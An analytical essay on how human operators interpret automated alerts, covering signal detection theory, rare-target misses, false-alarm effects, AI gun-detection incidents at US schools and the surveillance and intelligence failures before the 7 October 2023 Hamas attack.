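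The experiments support the limited claim that a mark in the wrong place can make people miss a target they would otherwise have found, particularly one that is hard to see. This can happen to trained people who know that the software makes mistakes, even if they don't trust it. Parasuraman and Manzey's account of automation bias as a matter of attention fits these results better than carelessness does.

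### What carries over to live video

Reviewing a single flagged image, as ZeroEyes' staff do, is the closest parallel to airport screening. If the software marks an umbrella and there is a real gun at the edge of the picture, the reviewer is in much the same position as a screener given a miscue. The airport results suggest that the reviewer would be somewhat more likely to miss the gun than without the mark, especially if the gun is small or partly hidden.

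Watching a wall of live monitors differs from screening X-rays in ways that could make these misses more or less likely. An X-ray image stays still, so a knife in it remains on screen until the screener decides. On live video, a person may draw a gun and leave the picture while the guard is checking an alert on another monitor. But movement can also attract the guard's attention back to a feed, giving the guard another chance to spot the gun if it is still in view.

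The experiments also showed the marked and unmarked areas in a single picture. At the invented school, with only the outdoor cameras connected, the unmarked area would include 20 indoor feeds that the software never examines. No participants in the experiments described here had to respond to alerts on some cameras while watching for events on others that had no detector. A test of this would need an unaided comparison group and would have to count misses during alerts separately from misses when there were no alerts.

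The distinction matters because a camera detector may produce no alerts for most of a shift. Suppose the guard gets 12 alerts an hour and spends 30 seconds on each. Alerts then draw attention away from the other feeds for six minutes an hour. Attention capture and stopping early can do little damage outside those six minutes, but a habit of treating unmarked feeds as clear could affect the other 54. The best evidence for that habit comes from the film readers, but the researchers could not assign them to groups at random, and the readers were examining X-rays rather than watching a corridor where nothing had happened all day.

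## Why ambiguous signals are read as harmless

An operator who looks at the right part of the right feed can still miss a gun by deciding that it is something else. Suppose a student at the invented school walks down a corridor with a dark object half hidden by a sleeve. One guard is watching an argument at the far end of the corridor and never notices the object. Another notices it, wonders whether it is a gun, decides it is probably a phone, and does nothing. Neither guard warns the school, but the remedies differ. A sharper picture or fewer feeds might help the first guard, while the second may need a different rule about which doubtful objects to report.

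Eye tracking can partly separate failing to notice a target from seeing it and judging it harmless. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, cite an earlier experiment in which targets were rare. In 76% of the misses, people never looked at the target, and in the rest they looked at it but did not report it. So only about a quarter of the misses look like cases of judging a target harmless, and some of those people may not have noticed the target, since people can look straight at something without taking it in.

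People further up a chain of command can also judge a signal harmless, as Israeli officers did with warnings they received before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023.

### The best criterion when guns are rare

In signal detection terms, a guard who dismisses doubtful objects has a strict criterion. Whether that is a mistake depends on how common guns are and how much each kind of error costs. The criterion with the lowest expected cost is

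c = ln[(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)] / d′,

where *p* is the prevalence, the share of images that show a gun, and ln is the natural logarithm.

If half the images show a gun and both errors are equally bad, the bracket equals 1, its logarithm is 0, and the best criterion for an operator with a d′ of 2 is midway between the two distributions. If only 1% of images show a gun and the errors are still equally bad, the bracket equals 99, its logarithm is about 4.6, and the best criterion is 4.6/2 = 2.3, which is very strict.

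| Images with a gun | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best criterion (c) | Guns reported | Harmless images reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1 | 1.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 1 | 2.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99 | 0 | 84% | 16% |

The operator's eyesight is the same in every row, but the best interpretation of an unclear image depends on how common guns are. Suppose an image looks exactly as much like a gun as like a phone. If half of all images show guns, the chance that this one does is 50%. If one image in 100 shows a gun, the chance is 1%, and an operator who calls such images harmless will be right 99 times out of 100.

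In a set of 10,000 images containing 100 guns in total, an operator using the strict criterion misses 90 guns and raises five false alarms, which makes 95 errors. With the middle criterion, the operator would miss only 16 guns but raise about 1,570 false alarms. If every error counts the same, the strict criterion is clearly better than the middle one, but it is hardly better than calling every image harmless without looking, which would produce 100 errors.

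A school would consider a missed gun worse than a needless phone call. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, that weighting exactly offsets the odds against a gun, and the best criterion returns to the middle. The strict operator's errors would then be as bad as about 8,900 false alarms, compared with 3,100 for an operator with the middle criterion.

An operator who dismisses nine guns out of ten may therefore be reasoning correctly, but from the consequences that operators experience, which can easily differ from those that matter to the school. A needless lockdown brings complaints the same afternoon, but a gun that an operator dismissed may never be discovered.

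### How people respond to rare targets

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. As Näsholm and colleagues summarise the results, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

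Fleck and Mitroff objected in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) that many such misses are hasty responses. They asked 20 people to look for tools among other objects and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Images with a tool | Missed, no correction key | Missed, with the key but before corrections | Missed after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
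| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

About 94% of the corrections were to misses. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that people had often noticed the tool but had already pressed the key for "absent". With corrections, prevalence no longer had a statistically significant effect. However, each group had only ten people, so the difference between 4% and 10% could be real.

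Their figures also show a limit of signal detection measures. For the group without the key, d′ is about 3.7 at all three prevalences, while the criterion rises from 0.6 to 1.0 to 1.4. (These are rough calculations, because each false alarm rate rests on only about four to seven errors.) This pattern could mean that only the amount of evidence people wanted changed, but a habit of pressing "absent" lowers hits and false alarms in much the same way as caution does. The formulas use only people's answers, so they can't reliably separate the two explanations.

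An ideal observer with a d′ of 3.7 who treated misses and false alarms as equally bad would miss about 3%, 10% and 27% of targets at the prevalences that Wolfe and colleagues used. Their participants did not miss much more than this. If those participants recognised tools about as well as Fleck and Mitroff's did, most of their misses at 1% prevalence would be expected even from such an ideal observer.

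Other experiments show the same pattern. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before reporting one, but rarity had no consistent effect on their ability to tell targets from non-targets. They found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. The size of the shift is less certain because smaller studies reported larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons came with enough data to include.

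Psychologists still disagree about why people miss rare targets. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, suggest that people may stop searching too soon, require more evidence to report a target, or press the wrong key. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, propose that people miss them because their minds wander. They asked 60 people to search for a letter T among Ls, and after a quarter of the trials asked whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect.

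If Dewis and colleagues are right, people fail to notice most rare targets rather than judging them harmless. But mind wandering does not seem to be the whole explanation, because people took longer to answer "absent" when their minds wandered, whereas low prevalence made them answer faster. The researchers also could not assign people to daydream, so something else, such as tiredness, could have caused both the wandering and the misses.

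### Rare events on moving displays

A guard watching live video of a corridor does not press a key to declare it empty, so the guard cannot answer "absent" too quickly or give up on a single image too soon. A reviewer who dismisses alerts one after another is more like the participants in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, especially if the picture disappears after each answer.

Becker and colleagues tested whether the effect also occurs on a continuous display. Some people watched 24 letter-like shapes drift across a screen for 24 minutes and pressed a key when they saw a target. Others searched a series of still displays of the same shapes. Across both tasks, people found 48% of targets when 40% of the still displays, or of the six-second periods on the moving display, contained one, and 44% when only 10% did. The effect was about the same size in both tasks. On the moving display, people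 found only 37% of the rare targets.

Becker and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, an object has to stand out more before people examine it at all. People would be applying a strict criterion for looking, before they judge what the object is. The researchers did not track eye movements, so this explanation remains a proposal.

An experiment with simulated surveillance footage found a larger difference. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) reports that 108 people watched four views at a time for two hours, counting and classifying hats while looking for threats. Those shown two threats missed about 45% of them, while those shown 25 threats missed 25%. Most of the missed events were blatant, such as someone brandishing a knife. People probably missed the knife because they were busy with the hats, not because they judged it harmless.

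People may be more likely to miss a rare kind of event even when other kinds are common. In Becker and colleagues' second experiment, half the displays or periods contained a target, but one letter appeared four times as often as the other. People found 41% of the common letters and 37% of the rare ones. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports a much larger gap among players of a game that involved looking for illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare items may also have been less familiar or harder to see. Even so, dealing with trespassers every day may not make a guard any better prepared to notice a gun.

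### What operators learn from feedback

Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion became stricter when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. In some tasks, withholding feedback can reverse the effect. Levari and others, whose work Caruso and colleagues discuss, asked people to sort items one at a time into categories with no sharp boundary. As one category became rarer, people who got no feedback began to include items they would previously have left out. A guard who gets no feedback as threats become rarer might start to see them in behaviour that once seemed ordinary.

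When people search without feedback, their shift towards answering "absent" has mostly been weaker or nonexistent, rather than reliably reversed. Fleck and Mitroff found a strong low-prevalence effect without giving feedback, so the effect does not require it.

In practice, a guard who reports a gun that turns out to be a phone usually finds out, but when a guard dismisses a real gun as a phone, usually nobody finds out. Feedback that reveals false alarms but hides misses should make the criterion for reporting stricter than complete feedback would, though none of these experiments tested this.

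### False alarms and the cry-wolf effect

People can also learn to read signals as harmless from software that raises many false alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a fail-safe approach in which designers set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing anything critical. Most of the resulting alarms are false, and people begin to respond more slowly or less often, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites estimates that 80% to 99% of hospital alarms are false or clinically insignificant, and describes staff who silence, disable or ignore them.

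False alarms lower the share of alerts that are real, so a reasonable operator will want more evidence before confirming one, even when neither angry nor exhausted.

Suppose a lax gun detector flags ten real guns and 990 harmless objects, while a strict one flags eight of the same guns and 72 harmless objects. The operator reviews every alert and distinguishes guns from harmless objects with a sensitivity (d′) of 2.

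| Detector | Share of alerts that are real | Guns confirmed if errors cost the same | Guns confirmed if a miss costs 99 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 1% | 1.0 of 10 | 8.4 of 10 |
| Strict | 10% | 3.7 of 8 | 7.9 of 8 |

If the operator treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, the school finds more guns with the detector that misses more of them. The detector that misses fewer does slightly better when the operator gives misses their proper weight.

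False alarms should mainly make operators less likely to act on alerts, while misses should mainly make them less likely to trust the detector's silence. An operator who has seen many false alarms but no misses could ignore alerts and still take silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. This would be the worst combination if a gun appeared on a camera that isn't connected to the detector.

Researchers disagree about whether false alarms discourage people from using a system more than misses do. They may, because false alarms are easier to notice. Earlier experiments also found that people used aids prone to false alarms less than aids prone to misses, even when researchers made the two kinds of error look alike.

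Bartlett and McCarley (2018), in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation whose response bias*, tried to repeat that result with a simulated baggage-screening task. Participants worked alone, with an aid prone to misses, or with one prone to false alarms. A points system encouraged them to be cautious about reporting targets, eager to report them, or neutral. People with the miss-prone aid were faster to report targets, whatever the points encouraged. But false alarms and misses did not generally differ in their effects on accuracy or response times. The experiment gives reason to doubt that false alarms are always worse than misses, but it does not show that they are harmless, or that months of them would have no more effect than one session.

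Driving experiments are just as mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that participants ignored warnings when the system raised false alarms, whether it was fairly reliable or not. It also cites simulator studies in which compliance changed little when false alarm rates varied, and one in which false alarms helped because drivers who ignored an unreliable system were less affected when it missed something.

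### Dismissing an object because there was no alert

A detector's silence might also persuade an operator that a suspicious object is harmless. Suppose a guard sees the dark object in the student's hand and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is a gun. The camera is connected to a detector that flags 90% of guns and almost never raises a false alarm. If there is no alert, the chance falls to

0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%.

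The guard would then have good reason to worry less. But the guard is unsure because the picture is unclear, and unclear pictures are also hard for software. If the detector flags only 30% of guns in pictures like this one, the absence of an alert lowers the chance of a gun only to about 7%. If the camera is not connected to the detector, the chance stays at 10%. A guard who applies the detector's advertised hit rate to every feed will be equally reassured in all three cases.

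This reasoning is plausible, but there is little evidence that operators follow it. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* uses "reliance" to describe behaviour without implying a particular mental cause. People who rely on silence may have seen something and dismissed it, or may never have looked.

The experiments on aided search do not show whether people dismiss ambiguous signals that the software has not flagged. The film readers who missed cancers that their software had not marked may have dismissed doubtful areas, but they may also have searched those areas less. Airport screeners found most of the bombs that had no frame, so the lack of a frame did not lead them to dismiss everything unusual. Most of the simulator students who missed an unannounced red gauge probably had not looked at it.

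A direct test would show people the same ambiguous objects, some of them guns and some harmless, with a silent detector and with no detector, and check that they noticed each one. If people with the silent detector reported fewer guns and fewer harmless objects, their criterion for reporting would have become stricter. If they reported fewer guns but just as many harmless objects, that would suggest they had become worse at telling the two apart.

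### Operators who wait before judging

Experienced camera operators may sometimes postpone a judgement to see what happens next. Howard, Troscianko and colleagues (2013), in *Suspiciousness perception in dynamic scenes*, showed one-minute clips of street footage to 11 operators from Manchester City Council's control room and 33 students. Viewers pushed a joystick further forward the more suspicious the scene seemed, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

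The researchers reasoned that viewers would tend to look at the same spot when something suspicious was happening there. They calculated how soon joystick ratings tended to rise after people's gazes converged. The delay was 0.58 seconds for the students and 2.18 seconds for the operators, but the operators' delay was only 1.13 seconds on the 40 clips that both groups saw.

Howard and colleagues suggest that operators may wait for more information to avoid false alarms. Operators may instead find the relevant spot sooner, so that more time passes before they respond even if they don't decide to wait. The correlation between gaze and ratings was also very weak, at −0.07 for operators and −0.10 for students. The University of Bristol's press release, *'Waiting strategy' helps street camera operators to judge suspicious events*, gives the two-second figure but not the shorter one for the shared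 clips.

On average, the operators rated the shared clips about as suspicious as the students did. But while an operator waits, the practical effect is the same as a harmless verdict, because nobody responds. A delay of one or two seconds will rarely matter when someone is loitering in a car park, but on a wall of changing feeds the person may leave the picture before the operator has decided.

### Kenwood High School

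If people always read unclear pictures as harmless, the false gun alert at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County would have ended within two minutes. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline for the evening of 20 October:

- **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert's software issued an alert.
- **7:05 to 7:06 p.m.** Two school safety officials and a safe-schools facilitator with the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
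- **7:17 p.m.** The school's principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct.
- **7:23 p.m.** The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Under the district's procedure, trained safety staff validate or cancel each alert, and only they notify the police. Principals receive alerts and cancellations for information, so the principal was not supposed to decide whether the alert was real.

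The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, reported the findings of an investigation by the state's Office of the Inspector General for Education. The principal opened the alert from a text message on a phone, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in could cause someone to overlook the text cancelling the alert. The principal tried to contact safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after the police said they had cleared the school grounds.

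So the principal reported an unclear picture, apparently believing that the question was still open, and did not knowingly overrule the reviewers. Differences in experience may help explain why the safety staff had judged the same alert harmless. The district's staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, fewer than 1% of which required a call to the police. Central reviewers handle alerts from every school and would have learned how rarely one is real. A principal who sees fewer alerts, and who would have to answer for a shooting at the school, has reason to use a laxer criterion. It is unclear from the inspector general's reported findings whether the principal reasoned this way.

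The alert went to 15 people, five from the school system and ten from the police department, and that number may also have mattered. If any one of them can prompt a police response, the most easily alarmed person sets the criterion for the whole group. If each recipient independently escalated 1% of false alerts, the chance that at least one of the 15 would escalate a given false alert would be 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%. The true figure would be lower because people looking at the same picture will not make independent mistakes, but adding recipients can only raise it. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages.

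The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand rather than to the bag of crisps. An Omnilert spokesperson attributed it to the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. Police showed the picture to the student, Taki Allen, who disagreed that the bag looked like a gun.

The inspector general found that the software showed no bias because it does not consider race or gender. Allen's grandfather still believes that racial bias played a part, and asked whether the principal would have called for help if Allen and his friends, who are Black, had been white. The finding about the software does not answer his question, which is about the principal's judgement. The same picture can seem more threatening to a viewer who expects a threat from the person in it.

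Simpson reported in November 2026 that the four students are suing the principal, a school safety officer, the school system, the school board, the police department and Omnilert. The students' account of being handcuffed and searched, which no court had yet tested, illustrates how a false alarm can do far more harm than a needless phone call. If officers may arrive with guns drawn, the harm from a miss is a smaller multiple of the harm from a false alarm, so the best criterion for raising an alarm is stricter than it would be if they came to ask a question.

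### The clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School

The ZeroEyes analysts responsible for rejecting false alerts seem to have passed one on in the clarinet case at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. Jacobs infers from the school's "code red" lockdown that the human check "apparently failed". The inference is reasonable given the procedure, but Jacobs includes no account from the analysts of what they saw or decided.

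The school's principal later asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon. If the student was holding the clarinet like a rifle, the analysts may have doubted the picture but reported it to be safe, which would suggest a lax criterion. They may equally have been sure that it was a gun, in which case the problem would be poor sensitivity. A single false alarm is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

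ZeroEyes' analysts also have different incentives from a guard inside the school. A missed gun could ruin the company's reputation, while the burden of a needless lockdown falls mostly on the students and the police. This should push analysts towards reporting doubtful objects, even though real guns are rare. Measuring this effect would require knowing how many alerts they dismissed and how many of those showed real guns. The school district gave reporters no figures on confirmed threats, and ZeroEyes has released little data about its accuracy.

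## The Gaza border surveillance system on 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel that killed more than 1,200 people. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) later counted about 5,500 attackers and 114 breaches in the border fence, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*. Israel had covered that border with cameras and sensors, and several soldiers and analysts had noticed and reported signs of an attack. Many commentators concluded that the army had trusted its technology too much, but that does not easily explain why there were human warnings.

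The evidence is incomplete. The IDF published its main inquiries in February 2025. A committee led by Sami Turgeman, a retired general, then reviewed 25 of the army's investigations and found a few of them unsatisfactory. According to Israel National News, the committee also said the army had not adequately investigated how it handled intelligence reports over the years. *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (Helm, 2026) reports critics' warnings that evidence is more likely to be lost the longer Israel waits for a state commission of inquiry. Much of the detail about the final night comes from journalists' unnamed sources.

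### The barrier and the people who watched it

The barrier was about 40 miles long. The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed* describes a double fence six metres high with cameras, sensors and remote-controlled machine guns, and a concrete base to stop tunnels. Globes' *Israel's defense undone by reliance on technology* reports that Israel completed it in December 2021 for 3.5 billion shekels and spent most of that on the underground part.

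Soldiers known as lookouts operated the cameras from control rooms. Ilnai (2024), in *'The errors didn't begin on Oct. 7'*, describes two companies of them working at Nahal Oz, a base less than a kilometre from Gaza. Carchidi (2023), in *The October 7 Hamas attack*, also describes people monitoring the footage and sensor data remotely. Neither mentions software that screened the camera feeds before people watched them, so the lookouts seem to have watched mostly unaided, with little automated output that could bias them.

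Other units monitored phones and radios. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, tracked Israeli SIM cards held by Hamas's elite force, the Nukhba. Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, intercepted communications. One of Ilnai's sources says Unit 8200 produced 98% of the intelligence reports reaching Southern Command, the headquarters responsible for the Gaza border. Officers there saw little beyond what the monitoring units passed on, much like someone reviewing a gun detector's alerts.

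### Gaps in the coverage

Southern Command had a warning model, a set of signs that together would indicate a Nukhba raid. Ilnai reports that its key assumption was that fighters preparing a raid would enter tunnels to approach the fence unseen, and their phone signals would vanish. At about 3 a.m. on 7 October, the head of Southern Command, Yaron Finkelman, learned that the phones were still on, so that sign was missing. But the fighters crossed above ground, carrying phones. If this report is right, the model had a coverage gap, because officers used it to look for raids in general when it could recognise only those that began in tunnels.

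The phones might have looked normal at 3 a.m. even if the fighters had planned to use tunnels. According to Ilnai, the lower ranks received their orders only at about 4 a.m., during prayers. According to the IDF inquiry into that night, however, Hamas briefed dozens of people on Friday afternoon, hundreds by the evening and thousands overnight (Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*).

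The same inquiry found a larger gap in coverage, because Unit 8200 had concentrated on Hamas's leaders and deliberately did not track lower-ranking commanders and fighters. Military Intelligence had no location data even while thousands of attackers' phones and radios were operating inside Israel. This is hard to reconcile with Ilnai's report that Unit 8200 and the Shin Bet both vouched for the fighters' phones, unless they were tracking only some of those phones. Yet *The signs were there* (Ilnai, 2024) reports that Southern Command spent the night waiting for an update from Unit 8200. Anyone reassured by the lack of an update was relying on a source that could not have reported most of the preparations.

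An IDF inquiry found that only three of the region's five surveillance balloons were working, Israel National News reports, but Globes reported in November 2023 that there were three balloons and that all had failed weeks earlier. The camera on the one drone that routinely flew over Gaza was not switched on until 4 a.m., according to Ynetnews' *Hamas used emoji code ahead of Oct. 7 attack, report reveals*. None of these accounts establishes what more working balloons or an earlier drone search would have shown.

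The army's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, knew that the system for detecting divers was working badly, so when aides called him that night he worried about an attack from the sea and asked for troops at Zikim Beach (Ilnai (2026), in *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7*). Finkelman found that a squad already reinforced the beach every morning, and he sent no more troops to Zikim, where nineteen people died.

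When the attack began at 6:29 a.m., Hamas also created new gaps in coverage. Snipers shot at cameras, while drones dropped explosives on communication towers and remote-controlled guns. A soldier at the Kissufim base told Israeli television that the lookouts there eventually could no longer observe the border.

At Nahal Oz, however, the lookouts saw the attackers approaching. According to Ynetnews' *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts*, an IDF inquiry found that one lookout reported the first group at 6:31, before it had broken through the fence. Others reported breaches at 6:33 and 6:38, and by 6:42 their platoon commander had given every unit a full picture of where the attackers were. The base still fell, and 53 soldiers died there, including 16 lookouts.

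### Warnings in the months before

Amit Yerushalmi, who served as a lookout at Nahal Oz until about a month before the war, told a civilian inquiry that a convoy of around 30 pickup trucks carrying armed men drove along the border three times a day. She said the trucks stayed about 300 metres from the fence and stopped at every position, and that the lookouts reported everything. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, another lookout told the Israeli outlet N12 that she saw people with maps pointing at the fence the day before the attack, and that her commanders discounted her concerns.

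The IDF's inquiry into intelligence collection found that the lookouts' reports reached the command of the Gaza Division, its intelligence officer and regional commanders. The division, which guarded the border, did not interpret the reported activity as preparation for an attack.

Accounts differ on how seriously intelligence officials took the lookouts' reports. The father of Roni Eshel, a lookout killed at Nahal Oz, says nobody analysed what the lookouts collected. Southern Command intelligence officials told Ilnai that they had considered the reports but saw no change in Hamas's routine. Another of Ilnai's sources says the convoy grew from one truck to ten and then to 30, and everyone got used to it. The last two accounts could both be true, because an officer who compares each day's convoy with the previous day's will rarely see a change worth reporting, even if the convoy has grown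 to 30 times its original size.

In May 2022, Military Intelligence obtained a detailed Hamas plan, known as "Jericho Wall", to overrun bases and communities near Gaza. Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall': IDF dismissed repeated warnings* reports that most senior officers saw the plan as a guide for building up Hamas's forces, not as an attack Hamas would soon carry out. Only two or three junior non-commissioned officers insisted otherwise. One of them, identified as V., argued that Hamas was rehearsing the plan. The Gaza Division's intelligence officer called V.'s scenario "imaginary" and Hamas's exercises "showmanship".

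Three weeks before the attack, Unit 8200 produced a report on Nukhba drills in seizing villages and taking hostages. It went to the Gaza Division but not to Southern Command's intelligence unit, and the division did not take it seriously. Halevi says he learned of Jericho Wall only after the war had begun.

The officers who dismissed V. seem to have ruled out an attack on the scale of Jericho Wall, though they may have thought a smaller one possible. Southern Command's most extreme scenario for a surprise attack involved several dozen people crossing at six to eight points.

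### The night of 6–7 October

At about 9 p.m. on 6 October, the Shin Bet detected dozens of SIM cards switching on in Gaza. Officers at several headquarters discussed this and later signs for the rest of the night.

| Sign | How officers interpreted it | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| SIM cards switched on | A drill or, at worst, a small raid | Fighters were equipping themselves for an invasion |
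| Unusual movements within Hamas | Hamas feared an assassination after a leak from the Israeli cabinet | Squad commanders were hiding near the border |
| Nukhba phones still on | Fighters were following their routine | Hamas had not planned to send them through tunnels |
| No suspicious movement at the fence | The border was calm | Commanders were briefing a platoon one or two kilometres away |

Other signs included changes among Hamas's rocket and anti-tank units. Israeli intelligence had also detected Hamas's military chief, Mohammed Deif, entering an underground shelter, a detail that military censors allowed to be published in October 2026 (Ynetnews' *October 7*).

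Few people took the SIM cards as a sign of an attack, because previous activations had not led to one. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the Shin Bet's inquiry counted 45 cards and said that agents dismissed them because a similar number had come on at the same time the year before. Ilnai's sources say that the number was far larger this time. But some of the apparent false alarms may have been real warnings. Investigators have since learned that Hamas came close to carrying out Jericho Wall at least twice, around the Passover and Independence Day holidays of 2022 and 2023. One of the activations that officers had attributed to a drill was at Passover 2022. If Hamas called off an attack that day, the signal was accurate, and officers were wrong to treat it as a reason to discount later activations.

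Some officers did not find the signs reassuring. At 3:03 a.m., the Shin Bet told other security bodies that the activity "could point to Hamas offensive activity". It also sent a small team south. Before speaking to Finkelman at about 3:30, Halevi wrote himself a note not to think that this was nothing. He approved another drone for the Gaza Division and asked for ground forces at Zikim Beach and at the mouth of a known Hamas tunnel, but nobody sent a force to the tunnel.

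The main instruction was to avoid attracting attention. Officers feared that if troops moved, Hamas would realise that Israel was tracking its SIM cards, so they did not raise the alert level of the 671 soldiers guarding the border. The control rooms were ordered to scan suspicious buildings and infantry were told to stay away from the fence, but the battalions at the border were not told about the intelligence behind these orders. A lookout who knew about the SIM cards might have treated an ambiguous movement differently.

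### Considering the signs together

The military inquiry found that officers explained away each sign separately instead of considering them together. A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose one night in 1,000 precedes an attack, and each of five signs is three times as likely on such a night as on any other. One sign raises the chance of an attack from 0.1% to 0.3%, which an officer could reasonably dismiss. Five independent signs multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, and raise the chance to about 20%.

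The true figure would be lower if one harmless cause could produce several signs. For example, Hamas leaders who feared assassination might go underground and reposition their forces at the same time, so the officers' explanation was not absurd.

If officers think the fighters' phones are ten times less likely to stay on before an attack than at other times, phones that stay on lower the estimated chance of an attack from 20% to 2.4%. But if the attackers are not going to use tunnels, the phones are no evidence either way and the chance remains 20%.

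Giora Eiland, a retired general who once headed the army's planning division, argues in Globes that officers should also have considered how bad an attack would be and how little effort it would take to prepare. They could have woken the troops at 4 a.m. and put aircraft up for a few hours. If the chance of an attack is 2.4%, an alert is worthwhile when the harm it would prevent is more than 42 times the burden of the alert. If the chance is 20%, the harm only has to be about five times the burden. If the officers based their estimate of the harm on a few dozen raiders, they set too high a threshold for an alert.

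They also thought that an alert could expose a source that had taken years to develop. The IDF inquiry accepts that this concern was genuine but concludes that the army could have prepared better without revealing its sources.

### Rival explanations

Because the army relied on technology, it had little to fall back on when the cameras failed. *The Times of Israel*, summarising early reporting by *The New York Times*, says that faith in the barrier led the army to think it did not need large numbers of troops there. Avner Barnea, a former senior Shin Bet officer, told *Globes* that people who expect monitors to warn them do not imagine an enemy disabling the monitors. The reliance on technology may also explain why officers gave the lookouts' reports less weight than intercepted communications. An intelligence officer told Ilnai that the division's intelligence officers had become addicted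 to signals intelligence and ignored field reports.

Roni Numa, the retired general investigating how the army handled Jericho Wall, said in July 2026 that he was shocked to find people in the units who believed speech-to-text software could replace Arabic-speaking listeners (Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026)). He did not identify any warning that the army missed because of the software.

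Carchidi objects that the equipment mostly did what its designers intended, and that the failure lay in human strategy. The surveillance of the SIM cards supports him, because it produced a warning that officers discounted. Officers were also reluctant to believe V., who worked for the signals intelligence unit they supposedly trusted too much. If reliance on technology were the whole explanation, they should have been readier to believe both V. and the SIM card warning.

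A settled belief that Hamas was deterred explains this better. Officers who think an enemy does not want war will look for a harmless explanation of its SIM cards, convoys and exercises, whether the report comes from a soldier or a machine. Even the teams the army had set up to challenge its assumptions largely agreed in late September 2023 that Hamas's leader, Yahya Sinwar, was not seeking escalation. But this belief does not explain how the attackers disabled the cameras so quickly.

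Deception helps explain why the belief seemed reasonable. According to the early reports, Hamas commanders used channels they knew Israel was monitoring to say they did not want war. Protests at the fence gave Hamas cover to attach explosives to it and watch how the army responded. The weekly riots stopped on 6 October, and one duty intelligence officer later told investigators that the border was so quiet there was nothing to write in the daily report. But deception cannot excuse the handling of Jericho Wall, because Israel had obtained the plan Hamas was trying to hide. Turgeman's committee concluded that the surprise did not result from a lack of intelligence.

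Thin staffing explains what happened after 6:29 better than it explains the missed warnings. Nahal Oz had 162 soldiers that morning, about half its weekday number, and a single sentry guarded the whole base. The tank crews were not on standby. The Gaza Division had transferred three battalions to the West Bank weeks earlier, according to Wagner (2024). More troops would not have made a senior officer believe V, but they could have slowed the attack even if nobody had predicted it.

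These explanations overlap, since the army could spare troops for the West Bank partly because it trusted the barrier and partly because it thought Hamas was deterred. Carchidi says it is unclear whether the army cut its presence at the border mainly because it trusted the technology or because of threats elsewhere.

### Where automation bias fits

The lookouts are a poor example of automation bias. They watched the feeds themselves, reported what they saw and continued to do so under attack. The lack of software detections did not lead the officers who received their reports to dismiss them.

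The warning model is a closer match for automation bias. Southern Command's intelligence officer seems to have consulted it as soon as he heard about the SIM cards, and the continuing phone signals counted against a raid. Treating those signals as evidence that the fighters were staying put resembles relying on a detector that has not raised an alarm. But the model may have been no more automated than a checklist, and the officer did not treat it as conclusive. He told Finkelman that Hamas was more alert than usual and that he did not know why. The model's blind spot is therefore better evidence of a coverage gap than of automation bias. The gap in Unit 8200's monitoring of ordinary fighters is a clearer example, because the inquiry confirmed it and officers were waiting to hear from the unit.

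The decision to replace soldiers with sensors looks more like automation complacency, though among planners over several years rather than in an operator during a watch. Eviatar Matania, the founder of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, told Globes that such systems always need backups so that one failure cannot disable the whole system. By that standard, the army relied too heavily on the barrier, even if the cameras had worked perfectly until that morning.

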